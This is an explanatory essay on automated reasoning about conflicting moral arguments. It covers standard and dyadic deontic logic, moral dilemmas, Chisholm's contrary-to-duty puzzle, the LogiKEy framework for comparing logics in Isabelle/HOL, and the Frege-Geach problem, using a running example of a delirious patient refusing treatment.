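# Automated Reasoning about Conflicting Moral Arguments

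## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Automated reasoning about conflicting moral arguments combines logic, computer science and ethics. Researchers write moral claims as formulas in a formal language and run programs on them to find where the claims conflict and, if possible, which to keep. The claims come from moral arguments and moral positions. A moral argument is a set of premises, at least one of them moral, offered in support of a moral conclusion. A moral position is the whole set of principles and verdicts on cases that a person holds. The work belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies how to make the behaviour of machines morally acceptable, though much of it applies equally well to arguments between people.

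The question in its present form comes from Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*. One of their seven requirements is that automated reasoners can "detect and resolve inconsistencies arising from competing arguments and positions on moral matters", and can keep doing so over time as reasoning meets counter-reasoning. They had a practical situation in mind, in which a program receives conflicting reports from several others and must soon make a recommendation anyway. The question they answer is much narrower than the one they ask. Their worked example concerns a factual dispute about who is inside a building that a military squad may destroy. They set ethical dilemmas aside, remarking only that no logic-based machine could resolve one without a general capacity to adjudicate between incompatible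 arguments.

Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, consider a machine that has several workable actions open to it and needs an ethically informed way to choose one. Different principles will recommend different actions. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, two of the co-authors, claim that every credible ethical theory, code or principle consists of declarative statements. "It's impermissible to steal", for example, asserts something, so it can serve as a premise. If they are right, the tools that logicians built for mathematics can be applied to ethics too, and researchers have already tried this. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) describes how Hyper, a program built for ordinary logic, can prove properties of ethical codes once someone has translated them into a logic of obligation.

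### Leibniz's hope

The ambition is much older than computers. In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a "universal characteristic", a system of written signs in which simple ideas would have simple signs and complex ideas would have combinations of those signs. Fixed rules for transforming the signs would turn reasoning into calculation and make a fallacy as easy to see as an arithmetic error. *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012), the English version of Couturat's French study of 1901, recounts that Leibniz expected quarrelling philosophers to take up their pens and say "Let us calculate!" In a letter of 1677 he wrote that with such signs people could reason in metaphysics and ethics more or less as they do in geometry. He also began to develop a logic of duty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he defined the obligatory as what is necessary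 for a virtuous person, the permitted as what is possible for such a person and the forbidden as what is impossible, so that the known laws of necessity and possibility also applied to obligation and permission.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Influence on 19th Century Logic* records that one biographer, Guhrauer, put Leibniz's plan almost on a par with the philosopher's stone, and that the philosopher Trendelenburg wanted to keep the signs and drop the calculating. Couturat draws a more lasting difficulty from Leibniz's own examples, which is that every deduction is relative to its premises. Anyone who accepts the premises must accept the consequences, but nobody has to accept the premises. Two people who start from different moral premises will reach different conclusions even if neither makes an error, so calculation can settle a dispute only between people who already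 agree on the premises.

### A patient who refuses treatment

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, give a case small enough to follow through every stage of the work. It comes from a collection of 103 short pieces of reasoning, 47 of them in patterns typical of medical ethics, which they assembled to test how well programs handle moral explanations. A patient with a high fever and severe confusion refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. One should respect other people's autonomy, which normally counts against treating. Promoting other people's wellbeing is good, which counts in favour. Farjami and colleagues reason that a refusal made without mental competence does not express an autonomous decision, so the reason not to treat no longer applies and the reason to treat remains.

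They state all the facts at once. The case is more instructive if the doctor hears the refusal in the morning and learns of the fever only at noon, from the temperature chart. In the morning there are two serious considerations on opposite sides. By noon one of them no longer applies, although neither principle has changed.

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which a patient also refuses medicine. Respect for autonomy then conflicts with beneficence, the duty to do good. If the patient did not refuse, giving the medicine would satisfy both principles, so they conflict only given particular facts, such as the refusal.

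### Formulas, proofs and programs

A formula is a sentence in an artificial language whose grammar prevents ambiguity. In the formulas below, R stands for "the patient refuses the treatment", N for "the patient needs the treatment to survive" and T for "the doctor treats". The symbol ¬ means "not", → means "if … then" and O means "it is obligatory that". The autonomy principle can then be written crudely as R → O¬T, and the wellbeing principle as N → OT. Logics with operators for the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden are called deontic logics.

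An inference is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. For example, O¬T follows validly from R → O¬T and R. Validity concerns only the step from premises to conclusion, so this inference would still be valid if respect for autonomy were a bad principle.

A set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true together, and inconsistent otherwise. A contradiction follows from any inconsistent set, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A program working from inconsistent premises could therefore prove that the doctor must treat, that the doctor must not, and any unrelated claim. For this reason, Farjami and colleagues check their premises for contradictions before a program tries to prove the conclusion.

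An automated reasoner is a program that draws conclusions from formulas by fixed rules of inference. A theorem prover is an automated reasoner that searches for a proof of a target formula from given premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001, revised 2024) describes two methods. Some provers build the proof step by step from the premises. Others add the denial of the target to the premises and try to derive a contradiction, which would show that the target follows. A prover of the second kind is also an inconsistency detector, because any contradiction it derives without the denied target must come from the premises alone.

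If the prover's rules are sound, meaning that they never lead from truths to a falsehood, the proofs it finds are reliable. In first-order logic, the standard language with "all" and "some", a suitable search will find a contradiction in any inconsistent set of statements in finitely many steps, but it may run forever on a consistent set. If a prover has run for an hour without finding a contradiction, the set may therefore still be inconsistent.

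A model finder searches for a situation, which logicians call a model, in which all the given formulas are true. Finding one such situation proves the formulas consistent. Given the two crude principles and N, but no statement about refusal, it could return a situation in which the patient needs the treatment and accepts it, and the doctor rightly treats. A solver decides whether a set of constraints can all be satisfied at once. In the simplest case, the constraints are built only from letters that are each either true or false. Since n letters allow only 2ⁿ combinations, a solver for such constraints always reaches an answer eventually, although with a few hundred letters it needs a better method than trying every combination.

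In the logic described so far, adding premises never invalidates an inference, so if O¬T follows from what the doctor knew in the morning, it still follows once the temperature chart is added. That is the wrong result for the patient with the fever, since at noon the doctor ought to withdraw the morning's conclusion. The doctor needs defeasible reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that in such reasoning the premises support the conclusion, but they could be true and the conclusion false, and further information may defeat it. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey. Learning that the lighting is odd would remove that support without showing that the wall is some other colour. An attack of this kind, on the step from premises to conclusion, is called an undercut. The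 fever undercuts the argument from autonomy in the same way, because it stops "the patient refuses" from supporting "the doctor should not treat" without itself being a reason to give anybody this medicine.

### Four things that go by the name of moral inconsistency

Suppose one nurse reports that the patient is lucid and another reports delirium. Their beliefs about the facts contradict each other, but they may share all their moral convictions. Bringsjord and colleagues work through a military case of this sort, in which drones and a radar give conflicting reports about who is in a building, and a bug makes one drone report a person as both inside and not inside. The remedy is to repair the instrument and look again.

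Suppose a doctor rules on Monday that a delirious patient's refusal is binding and on Tuesday that another's is not, though nothing distinguishes the two patients. The doctor's own verdicts contradict each other, and no instrument helps with that. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design*, tested three open language models for this fault. They asked each model differently framed questions about the same scenario, holding the school of ethics fixed, then translated the answers into logic and compared them in pairs. In the worst condition, 78% of the pairs contradicted each other. This figure needs some care because the models are small by current standards (7 to 20 billion parameters) and the translation relied partly on another language model. The reframed questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may be fair answers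 to different questions. Still, *Incoherent by Design* distinguishes whether a model's answers are, say, utilitarian from whether they are consistent with each other, which are easily confused.

Now suppose the patient is fully clear-headed. The doctor knows all the facts, has never wavered, and accepts both a duty to respect refusals and a duty to save lives, but no available action fulfils both. This is a moral conflict, and it can arise without the doctor having made any mistake. Nallur and colleagues describe a milder conflict in elderly care, where a robot with a camera lets relatives and carers be present remotely. The carer needs access to the patient, but the patient expects privacy in the bedroom. Whether someone who accepts two conflicting duties contradicts themselves depends on the deontic logic used.

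Finally, the clear-headed patient may have a physician who thinks that a competent refusal always decides the matter and a sister who thinks that saving a life always comes first. Their positions are opposed, but each may be entirely consistent on its own. If someone puts both positions into one file, a theorem prover will correctly find a contradiction, but that result won't settle the disagreement between the physician and the sister.

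Bringsjord and colleagues also call for a reasoner that can handle several kinds of inconsistency, but they classify these by logical form, such as an agent believing both a statement and its negation, or an ordinary contradiction in two-valued logic. This classification is independent of the one above, because believing both a statement and its negation has the same form whether the statement is about a temperature or a duty.

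The difference matters because a method may handle one of these problems and fail on another. The 2021 adjudicator grades a claim partly by how many agents believe it. This makes sense when the agents are sensors pointed at a building, but four relatives outvoting one physician is not the same kind of evidence about whether life outweighs autonomy. In the joint paper, Nallur proposes that a machine facing principles that recommend different actions should follow the one its immediate stakeholders prefer. This can resolve a conflict of duties, but not when the stakeholders disagree with each other, as the physician and the sister do. A consistency check that catches the doctor who changed verdicts between Monday and Tuesday will still pass a doctor who consistently holds that no patient's refusal counts for anything.

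### Representing, detecting, resolving

Any system in this field has to represent moral positions as formulas, detect conflicts among them and resolve those conflicts. Success at one of these tasks is not evidence of success at the others.

Formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into formulas, settles much before any program runs. R → O¬T covers every refusal, including delirious ones, so whoever writes it has already decided that a refusal made in a fever still counts. The translation also affects whether a program can detect a conflict. If the physician's "treat" becomes T and the sister's "give her the medicine" becomes M, no program will find the conflict until somebody adds that giving the medicine is a way of treating.

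Once the formulas share a vocabulary, detection can be quick. With ∧ for "and", take the doctor's situation in the morning:

- R → O¬T
- N → OT
- R
- N
- ¬(OT ∧ O¬T)

The last line rules out opposite obligations. A prover can derive O¬T from R and the autonomy principle, and OT from N and the wellbeing principle, so the set is inconsistent.

Resolution is harder, because deleting any one of the five lines restores consistency. The doctor could give up the autonomy principle or the wellbeing principle, doubt that the patient really refused, doubt that the patient needs the treatment, or accept that obligations sometimes collide. Consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one of these options over another. Bringsjord and colleagues also allow for tolerating an inconsistency where necessary and reasoning around it, which requires a logic in which a contradiction does not entail every statement.

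The temperature chart suggests a repair that weakens the autonomy principle instead of deleting it. Let C stand for "the patient is competent to decide", replace the principle with (R ∧ C) → O¬T, and add ¬C. O¬T then no longer follows, OT does, and the formulas are consistent. Most doctors would find this repair obvious, but nothing in the original five formulas points to it. It comes from knowing that refusals matter because they normally express a person's own decision. In the work of Farjami and colleagues, people supplied that knowledge. Their example includes the conclusion "You ought to give this treatment" and an explanation, and the system translates the explanation, checks it for contradictions and revises its steps until a prover accepts it. This tests representation and proof, since the resolution is given in advance. Adding C to the principle also resolves the conflict only because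 the patient has a fever. If the chart had shown a clear-headed patient, C would be true, the amended principle would yield O¬T, and the contradiction would return.

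## How logics of obligation represent moral conflict

The contradiction in the doctor's case depended on the last of the five formulas, ¬(OT ∧ O¬T), which rules out opposite obligations. Nobody in the hospital had asserted this formula, but it follows from an axiom of standard deontic logic, the system that most later ones extend or amend. Anyone who adopts that logic therefore accepts the formula before adding any moral claims.

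### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic. Permission and prohibition are abbreviations: Pp ("p is permitted") stands for ¬O¬p, and Fp ("p is forbidden") for O¬p. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents, two axioms and a rule govern O:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it is obligatory that q holds whenever p does, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
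- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. By the definition of P, this means that whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

Logicians call the system KD after its two axioms. The necessitation rule oddly makes every logical truth obligatory, for instance that the doctor either treats the patient or does not. Few people defend the rule for its own sake, but it keeps the system within a well-studied family of logics.

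O is usually interpreted using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. For any given world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world holds in them. Op is true in a world if p is true in every world acceptable from it. People break their duties, so our own world may not be one of the acceptable ones, and p does not follow from Op.

Axiom D corresponds to the requirement that there is always at least one acceptable world. Given such a world, OT and O¬T can't both be true, because the doctor would have to both treat and not treat in it. Standard deontic logic therefore assumes that every duty is fulfilled in at least one possible world, which people who believe in tragic choices deny.

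### From one conflict to everything

Here is the patient's case again, with D taken from the logic instead of from the doctor:

1. R → O¬T (the autonomy principle)
2. N → OT (the wellbeing principle)
3. R (the patient refuses)
4. N (the patient needs the treatment)
5. O¬T (from 1 and 3)
6. OT (from 2 and 4)
7. OT → ¬O¬T (axiom D)
8. ¬O¬T (from 6 and 7)

Lines 5 and 8 contradict each other. Now let X be any sentence at all, such as "the doctor ought to burn the patient's records", and let ∨ mean "or". Two more steps prove it:

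9. O¬T ∨ X (from 5, because adding an alternative to a true statement leaves it true)
10. X (from 8 and 9, because 8 eliminates the first alternative)

The same two steps also prove that the doctor ought not to burn the records. Because of this problem, which logicians call explosion, the doctor learns nothing from a proof based on these premises.

Removing D makes the doctor's position formally consistent but no more useful, because it still implies that everything is obligatory. Lines 7 and 8 disappear, and the prover can no longer prove arbitrary claims about the patient's temperature. But ¬T → (T → X) is a logical truth, so necessitation gives O(¬T → (T → X)), and two uses of K turn this into O¬T → (OT → OX). Since the doctor has both O¬T and OT, OX follows for every X, and everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this principle deontic explosion,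 and they count a deontic logic as conflict-tolerant only if the principle fails in it.

### Why a dilemma yields a contradiction

The patient's case is unusually simple because T and ¬T are exact opposites. Many conflicts instead involve two separate acts that can't both be done. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, describes a woman who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven (A) and another at a distant gym at the same time (B). She ought to do A, she ought to do B, and she can't do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that these three statements contain no contradiction. Even OA and O¬A don't contradict each other, because the denial of OA is ¬OA.

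The contradiction appears when two further principles join them. Agglomeration is the principle that separate obligations combine into one obligation to do everything they require. The other principle is that "ought" implies "can". With ◇ for "the agent can bring it about that", the derivation runs as follows:

1. OA
2. OB
3. ¬◇(A ∧ B)
4. (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B) (agglomeration)
5. O(A ∧ B) → ◇(A ∧ B) ("ought" implies "can")
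6. O(A ∧ B) (from 1, 2 and 4)
7. ◇(A ∧ B) (from 5 and 6)

Line 7 contradicts line 3. Anyone who wants to avoid this has to give up one of the first five lines.

Bernard Williams rejected line 4, agglomeration, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). He argued that people in a conflict think they ought to do each of two things, and can do each, but do not think they ought to do both. On this view, the conflict comes from the state of the world rather than from logic. Agamemnon seems to face a flat "ought" and "ought not", because a goddess will release his fleet only if he sacrifices his daughter. Williams redescribed the case as two duties, to further the expedition and to refrain from killing, which Agamemnon could have fulfilled together if no goddess had intervened. Van Fraassen later rejected agglomeration too, while Lemmon and Trigg instead rejected line 5, treating dilemmas as counterexamples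 to "ought" implies "can".

Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) defined a set of moral rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there. The doctor's two principles pass this test, because they never conflict in a world where nobody refuses a treatment they need. Williams mentions a man who thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting. His code fails the test, because he could not do both in any possible world. Marcus's definition does not block any line of the derivation, but it implies that a dilemma is no evidence of a defect in the code, since the code yields a contradiction only in combination with unlucky facts and the two extra principles.

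A model finder given only the autonomy and wellbeing principles will find a model, even in standard deontic logic. Once the facts R and N are added, no model exists. A report that a doctor's position is "consistent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the formulas included the facts of the case.

Marcus's test may still be too easy to pass. Defence lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and owe the court candour, and they can't honour both when a client commits perjury. The two duties pass the test because lawyers could honour both in a world without perjury, but this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has committed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who object to dilemmas want a moral theory to guide action as well as be consistent.

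Some philosophers deny that lines 1 and 2 are ever both true in the relevant sense. In many cases one duty overrides the other. Someone who has borrowed a weapon should not return it while its owner is out of his mind, and almost nobody thinks this a tragedy. This view has more trouble when both duties come from the same principle, because a principle cannot override itself. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she does not choose. Zimmerman and others reply that Sophie has just one obligation, to save one child or the other. In symbols this is O(A ∨ B), which is consistent with ¬◇(A ∧ B). The reply seems right for a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers, but it is harder to accept for Sophie, who will feel guilty whatever she does.

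Defenders of dilemmas take that guilt as evidence that she has done wrong either way. Their opponents answer that she may only be feeling intense regret, like an army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the feeling is warranted guilt already assumes that she faces a dilemma, so the argument from feeling is weak on its own.

Rejecting agglomeration, as Williams does, does not block a second derivation of a contradiction, which uses neither agglomeration nor "ought" implies "can". If A and B cannot both be done, then doing B means not doing A. Suppose that whatever an obligatory act necessarily brings with it is also obligatory. Then OB yields O¬A, while OA and axiom D yield ¬O¬A. The usual response is to reject that supposition. Most of the debate has concerned the first derivation, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia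 of Philosophy, the principles in the second are harder to give up.

### Duties that arise from broken duties

Someone could avoid all of this by denying that dilemmas exist. A puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 is more awkward, because it needs only a person who has done something wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a version in which someone promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and will see the friend on Saturday in any case. Let k stand for keeping the promise and a for apologising on Saturday:

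- Ok (the promise ought to be kept)
- O(k → ¬a) (it ought to be that if the promise is kept, there is no apology)
- ¬k → Oa (if the promise is not kept, an apology is obligatory)
- ¬k (the promise is not kept)

The four sentences tell an ordinary story and seem true together, but they are inconsistent in standard deontic logic. The first two imply O¬a by axiom K, the last two imply Oa, and axiom D rules out having both.

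Dropping D fails here for the same reason as before, since Oa and O¬a still make everything obligatory. It also leaves a smaller problem, which is that Ok and Oa combine into O(k ∧ a), a duty to keep the promise and also apologise for not keeping it. Rewriting the conditionals so that they match doesn't help either. If the second sentence becomes k → O¬a, it follows from ¬k alone, because "if … then" in this logic is true whenever its first part is false. If the third becomes O(¬k → a), it follows from Ok. Either change makes one of the four English sentences redundant, which is plainly wrong.

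Many logicians conclude that the fault lies in building conditional duties out of O and →. Dyadic deontic logic has a single operator with two places, O(q/p), for "q is obligatory given p". Instead of sorting worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, it ranks them from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. For the broken promise, a suitable ranking is:

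1. The promise is kept and there is no apology.
2. The promise is broken and there is an apology.
3. The promise is broken and there is no apology.

Suppose possible worlds are ranked from best to worst. In the best worlds, the promise is kept and there is no apology. Worlds where the promise is broken and an apology follows rank lower, and worlds where it is broken without an apology rank lower still. Worlds with a kept promise and a pointless apology can go anywhere below the best. This ranking gives three duties: to keep the promise, not to apologise if it is kept, and to apologise if it is broken. All three hold, and they are consistent with the promise being broken. Standard deontic logic cannot represent this because it does not distinguish among unacceptable worlds, and the duty to apologise depends on ranking a broken promise with an apology above one without.

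O(a/¬k) and ¬k do not yield Oa, so the promise-breaker cannot simply infer an actual duty from a conditional one. The unconditional duty in this ranking is O¬a, because the best worlds overall contain no apology. To get useful advice, the promise-breaker has to ask what is obligatory given the breach, and it is not obvious when a breach counts as given. Carmo and Jones (2002) separate ideal from actual obligations and let the actual ones depend on what is fixed, including what the agent has decided. One objection, raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone could then escape the actual duty to help on Friday just by deciding on Monday not to go. On a stricter view, the duty to apologise takes effect only once the promise can no longer be kept.

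In this notation, the delirious patient's doctor can hold both O(¬T/R), a duty not to treat given a refusal, and O(T/(R ∧ ¬C)), a duty to treat given a refusal made without competence. The first formula need not change when the doctor learns that the patient is delirious. But together the two formulas entail O(C/R), that given a refusal, the patient ought to be competent. If the best refusal worlds contain no treatment, and the best worlds with an incompetent refusal do contain it, then the patient is competent in all of the best refusal worlds. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. In Parent's example, one ought not to eat with one's fingers, but one ought to if served asparagus, and it follows absurdly that one ought not to be served asparagus.

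The opposite problem is that O(¬T/R) does not entail O(¬T/(R ∧ S)), where S is some irrelevant fact, such as its being Tuesday. If every duty lapsed whenever another fact was added, duties would be useless as guides to action. To fix this, Parent ranks worlds a second time, by how normal they are, and lets duties extend to new circumstances unless something overrides them.

None of this resolves a real dilemma. Suppose the patient is clear-headed and the doctor accepts both O(T/(R ∧ N)) and O(¬T/(R ∧ N)). Then no world where R and N hold can count as best, because it would have to contain both treatment and no treatment. With no best worlds to check, every claim O(X/(R ∧ N)) is trivially true. In system E, a dyadic logic due to Lennart Åqvist, this result is consistent but useless. In stronger systems that require that there always be a best world, it is a contradiction.

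### What tolerating conflict costs

A logic that allows genuine conflicts between duties has to block deontic explosion. One way is to reject agglomeration, as Williams did, but Beirlaen uses an example of John Horty's to show that this also blocks reasonable inferences. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, O(F ∨ S). Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight, O¬F. Obviously, he ought to perform alternative service, OS. The proof first uses agglomeration to combine the two duties into O((F ∨ S) ∧ ¬F). It then derives OS by inheritance, the principle that whatever follows logically from the content of a duty is also a duty. Without agglomeration the first step fails, and OS no longer follows.

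Beirlaen proposes applying agglomeration only to duties that the agent can fulfil together. Smith can fulfil both of his duties, so his conclusion still follows. The woman with two appointments at seven cannot keep both, so she does not acquire a duty to be in two places at once.

However, the restricted rule gives an unwanted result in the patient's case. The doctor has the obligations OT and O¬T. By inheritance, OT yields O(T ∨ X) for any X, such as "the doctor sings". The doctor can fulfil O(T ∨ X) and O¬T together by singing and not treating, so the restricted rule permits O((T ∨ X) ∧ ¬T). Inheritance then yields OX, which means that the doctor ought to sing. This argument has the same form as Smith's, but Smith's "fight or serve" came from a law, whereas the doctor's "treat or sing" came from weakening a duty to treat. The formulas contain no information about this difference.

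Beirlaen avoids this problem by writing conflicts as Williams did, as duties that clash only because of circumstances. If the doctor's duties are written as keeping the patient alive and respecting the refusal, they are logically compatible, so the argument for singing does not reach its last step. This works only if inheritance is limited to what follows from a duty by logic, without the help of circumstances. Beirlaen left the exact axioms for later work.

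Other logics block different steps. Strasser and colleagues restrict inheritance, so that a duty in conflict no longer generates weaker ones such as "treat or sing". Their logics are adaptive, meaning that they apply the restricted rule as freely as the premises allow. When the premises contain no conflict, they yield the same conclusions as standard deontic logic. *Nonmonotonic reasoning with normative conflicts in multi-agent deontic logic* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2012) goes further and gives up some inferences of classical propositional logic itself. Such a logic can drop the step from "T or X" and "not T" to X, which every version of explosion above has used in some form. This is a serious drawback, because people rely on that step constantly, in ethics and elsewhere.

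### Many logics, one prover

Building a new theorem prover for each of the many candidate logics would be slow. In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre note that there is no consensus on the best deontic logic and that the right choice may depend on the application. They propose letting researchers swap and compare logics. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), they develop this into a method called LogiKEy.

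The method relies on higher-order logic, a language in which one can make general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual things. That makes it expressive enough to define the operators of other logics. A deontic formula becomes a property of worlds, namely the property of being a world where the formula is true. O becomes a function that turns one such property into another. For standard deontic logic, with Rwv for "v is acceptable from w", the definition is:

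(Op)(w) means: for all v, if Rwv then p(v).

Axiom K and necessitation follow from this definition. D also becomes provable if the designer postulates that every world has at least one acceptable world. For system E, the designer replaces R with a relation of betterness between worlds and defines O(q/p) by the best p-worlds. The whole definition takes about thirty lines of code. Existing provers and model finders for higher-order logic, such as those in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, can then work with either logic without modification. Benzmüller and colleagues also cite a proof that the translation of E is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

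A LogiKEy project has three layers, with a logic at the bottom, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic above it, and applications at the top. If a theory gives absurd results, its designers may change the theory or the logic beneath it.

The first case study applies Chisholm's puzzle to European data protection law. Personal data must be processed lawfully, and the company must erase any data that have been processed unlawfully. A separate agreement requires the company to keep data that it processed lawfully. In the example, some of Peter's data have been processed unlawfully. When the researchers encoded this in standard deontic logic, the model finder Nitpick found no model, and a prover used axiom D to derive a contradiction within milliseconds. Provers also derived that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought not to, and that someone ought to kill Mary, who has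 no part in the example. In system E, Nitpick found a model of the same rules and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary.

That is an improvement, but it leaves open what the company should do with Peter's data. In E, the duty to erase the data is conditional on unlawful processing. The unconditional duty is to keep them, because in the best worlds the company processed them lawfully. The earlier paper by the same researchers reports that Carmo and Jones's logic does yield an actual duty to erase. So does input/output logic, which treats norms as rules that take facts as input and give obligations as output. All three logics avoid the contradiction, but the answer to what the company ought to do depends on which one it uses.

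These examples are very small, and a prover working in higher-order logic may never reach an answer. Nitpick also searches only finite models, so it could not help with a logic of action and time that requires infinite ones. The second, more ambitious case study concerns the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and wellbeing. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded the argument in an extension of Carmo and Jones's logic. The provers helped to find and repair some minor faults, and Isabelle/HOL then verified the derivation step by step. Sceptics can still reject Gewirth's premises, or the axioms added to specify the meaning of words like "good".

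Benzmüller and colleagues note that whether OT and O¬T are consistent depends on the logic. In standard deontic logic, they are inconsistent. Without the D axiom, they are consistent but make everything obligatory. In a conflict-tolerant logic, they are simply two conflicting duties. The doctor who holds them has the same convictions in each case. Choosing standard deontic logic means siding, perhaps unknowingly, with the philosophers who deny that dilemmas exist. Testing the same position in several logics at least shows which contradictions depend on that choice. Asserting both OT and ¬OT is a contradiction in every logic that keeps the classical meaning of "not".

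## Whether moral judgements can be written as formulas

Deontic logicians disagree about what follows from OT and O¬T, but they all assume that "the doctor ought to treat" can be a premise. Some philosophers deny even that, because they think moral sentences are closer to commands or exclamations than to statements. Others accept that moral sentences are statements but doubt that words like "autonomy" have one meaning, or that moral reasons follow rules general enough to write down. If any of these doubts is justified, even a prover that works perfectly could produce results that misrepresent the people whose positions were formalised.

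### Commands and joint obedience

Statements are inconsistent if they cannot all be true together. "Treat the patient!" is neither true nor false, so by this definition it can't be inconsistent with "Do not treat the patient!", which seems absurd. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised a similar puzzle about inference in the late 1930s. By the usual definition, only sentences that can be true or false can be premises or conclusions, yet people reason with commands all the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* gives Jørgensen's example, in which, from a command to keep promises and the fact that this is a promise, someone infers that they are to keep it.

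Jørgensen's dilemma matters in ethics because of non-cognitivism, the view that moral sentences are neither true nor false. In 1936, A. J. Ayer concluded from this view that "parsimony is a virtue" and "parsimony is a vice" cannot be incompatible, because neither expresses a proposition. He also held that people who seem to argue about values are really arguing about facts. If Ayer was right, a program that searches moral positions for contradictions can find only contradictions between factual claims.

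The most popular reply uses obedience in place of truth. Walter Dubislav observed that every command has a matching description, which is true if someone has obeyed the command. To reason from a command, one takes its description, draws a conclusion by ordinary logic and turns the conclusion back into a command. For example, "Thou shalt not kill" yields a command that Cain not kill Abel. E. J. Lemmon later applied the idea to inconsistency, defining a set of commands and statements as inconsistent if it is impossible for all the statements to be true and all the commands obeyed. This suits a theorem prover well, because the two commands about the patient become T and ¬T.

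Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, shows that several other definitions amount to Dubislav's, and argues that none of them explains what it is to infer a command. The same method fails for doubt, since someone may doubt that a friend is staying at his sister's place in San Francisco without doubting that he is in San Francisco, although the first description entails the second. It is also unclear where the inferred command comes from, since Jesus said "love your neighbour" but never "love Mr X". Hansen concludes that commands have no logic of their own, and that people reason instead with ordinary statements about what given commands require.

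These objections count against deriving new commands much more than against detecting conflicts. A nurse can see that nobody could obey both "treat" and "do not treat", and doesn't have to suppose that any further command exists. A theorem prover can also work with Hansen's alternative, because "according to the hospital's rules, the doctor ought to treat" is true or false.

A drawback of joint obedience is that it turns every moral conflict into an inconsistency. The woman who promised to be in two places at seven cannot keep both promises, so by Lemmon's definition her promises and the facts form an inconsistent set, whereas Williams would call her unlucky. Dubislav also assumed that all the commands come from one authority. Nobody can obey both the physician, who wants to respect the clear-headed patient's refusal, and the sister, who wants the patient treated, but neither has commanded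 anything impossible.

### Attitudes inside an "if"

Moral claims also occur inside longer sentences, where the comparison with commands breaks down. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, points out that "if murder is wrong" is good English and "if get me a beer" is not. The problem in the title, named after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach, concerns arguments like this one:

- Murder is wrong.
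- If murder is wrong, then stealing is permissible.
- So stealing is permissible.

The second premise is odd, but the argument is plainly valid. Suppose Ayer was right that moral sentences only vent feelings. "Stealing money is wrong" would then mean something like "dammit, stealing money!" (Schroeder 2012, *Frege–Geach problem*). Someone who asserts the first premise vents disapproval of murder. Someone who asserts the second does not, because they are only considering what would follow if murder were wrong. "Murder is wrong" would therefore have different meanings in the two premises, and the argument would equivocate, like inferring that Barclays is the edge of a river because it is a bank. The same worry applies to a prover that derives "the nurse ought to prepare the drip" from OT and a formula beginning "if OT", since that step is sound only if OT means the same thing in both places.

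One quick fix relies on a modest theory of truth, according to which "'murder is wrong' is true" just means that murder is wrong. Moral sentences then count as true or false without describing anything, and the ordinary logic of "if" applies to them. In reply, James Dreier invented the word "hiyo". People say "Bob is hiyo" to greet Bob, but the sentence has the grammar of a description. Nobody knows what "if Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton" means, even after learning the inference rules for "if". A theorem prover could still process the corresponding formula, so its ability to do so is no evidence that the formula means anything.

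Expressivists, who hold that moral sentences express attitudes, have tried to define consistency for attitudes. In Simon Blackburn's early version, "if murder is wrong, then stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of the combination of disapproving of murder and not disapproving of stealing. Anyone who accepts this conditional and disapproves of murder but not of stealing disapproves of their own state of mind, which Blackburn called fractured.

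Critics answered that a fractured mind is not the same as a contradiction. Mark van Roojen noticed that "it is wrong to disapprove of murder and not disapprove of stealing" expresses the same attitude that Blackburn assigned to the conditional. Replacing the conditional with this sentence should therefore leave the argument valid, but it clearly doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* adds the example "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is." Saying this is self-defeating, but both halves could be true.

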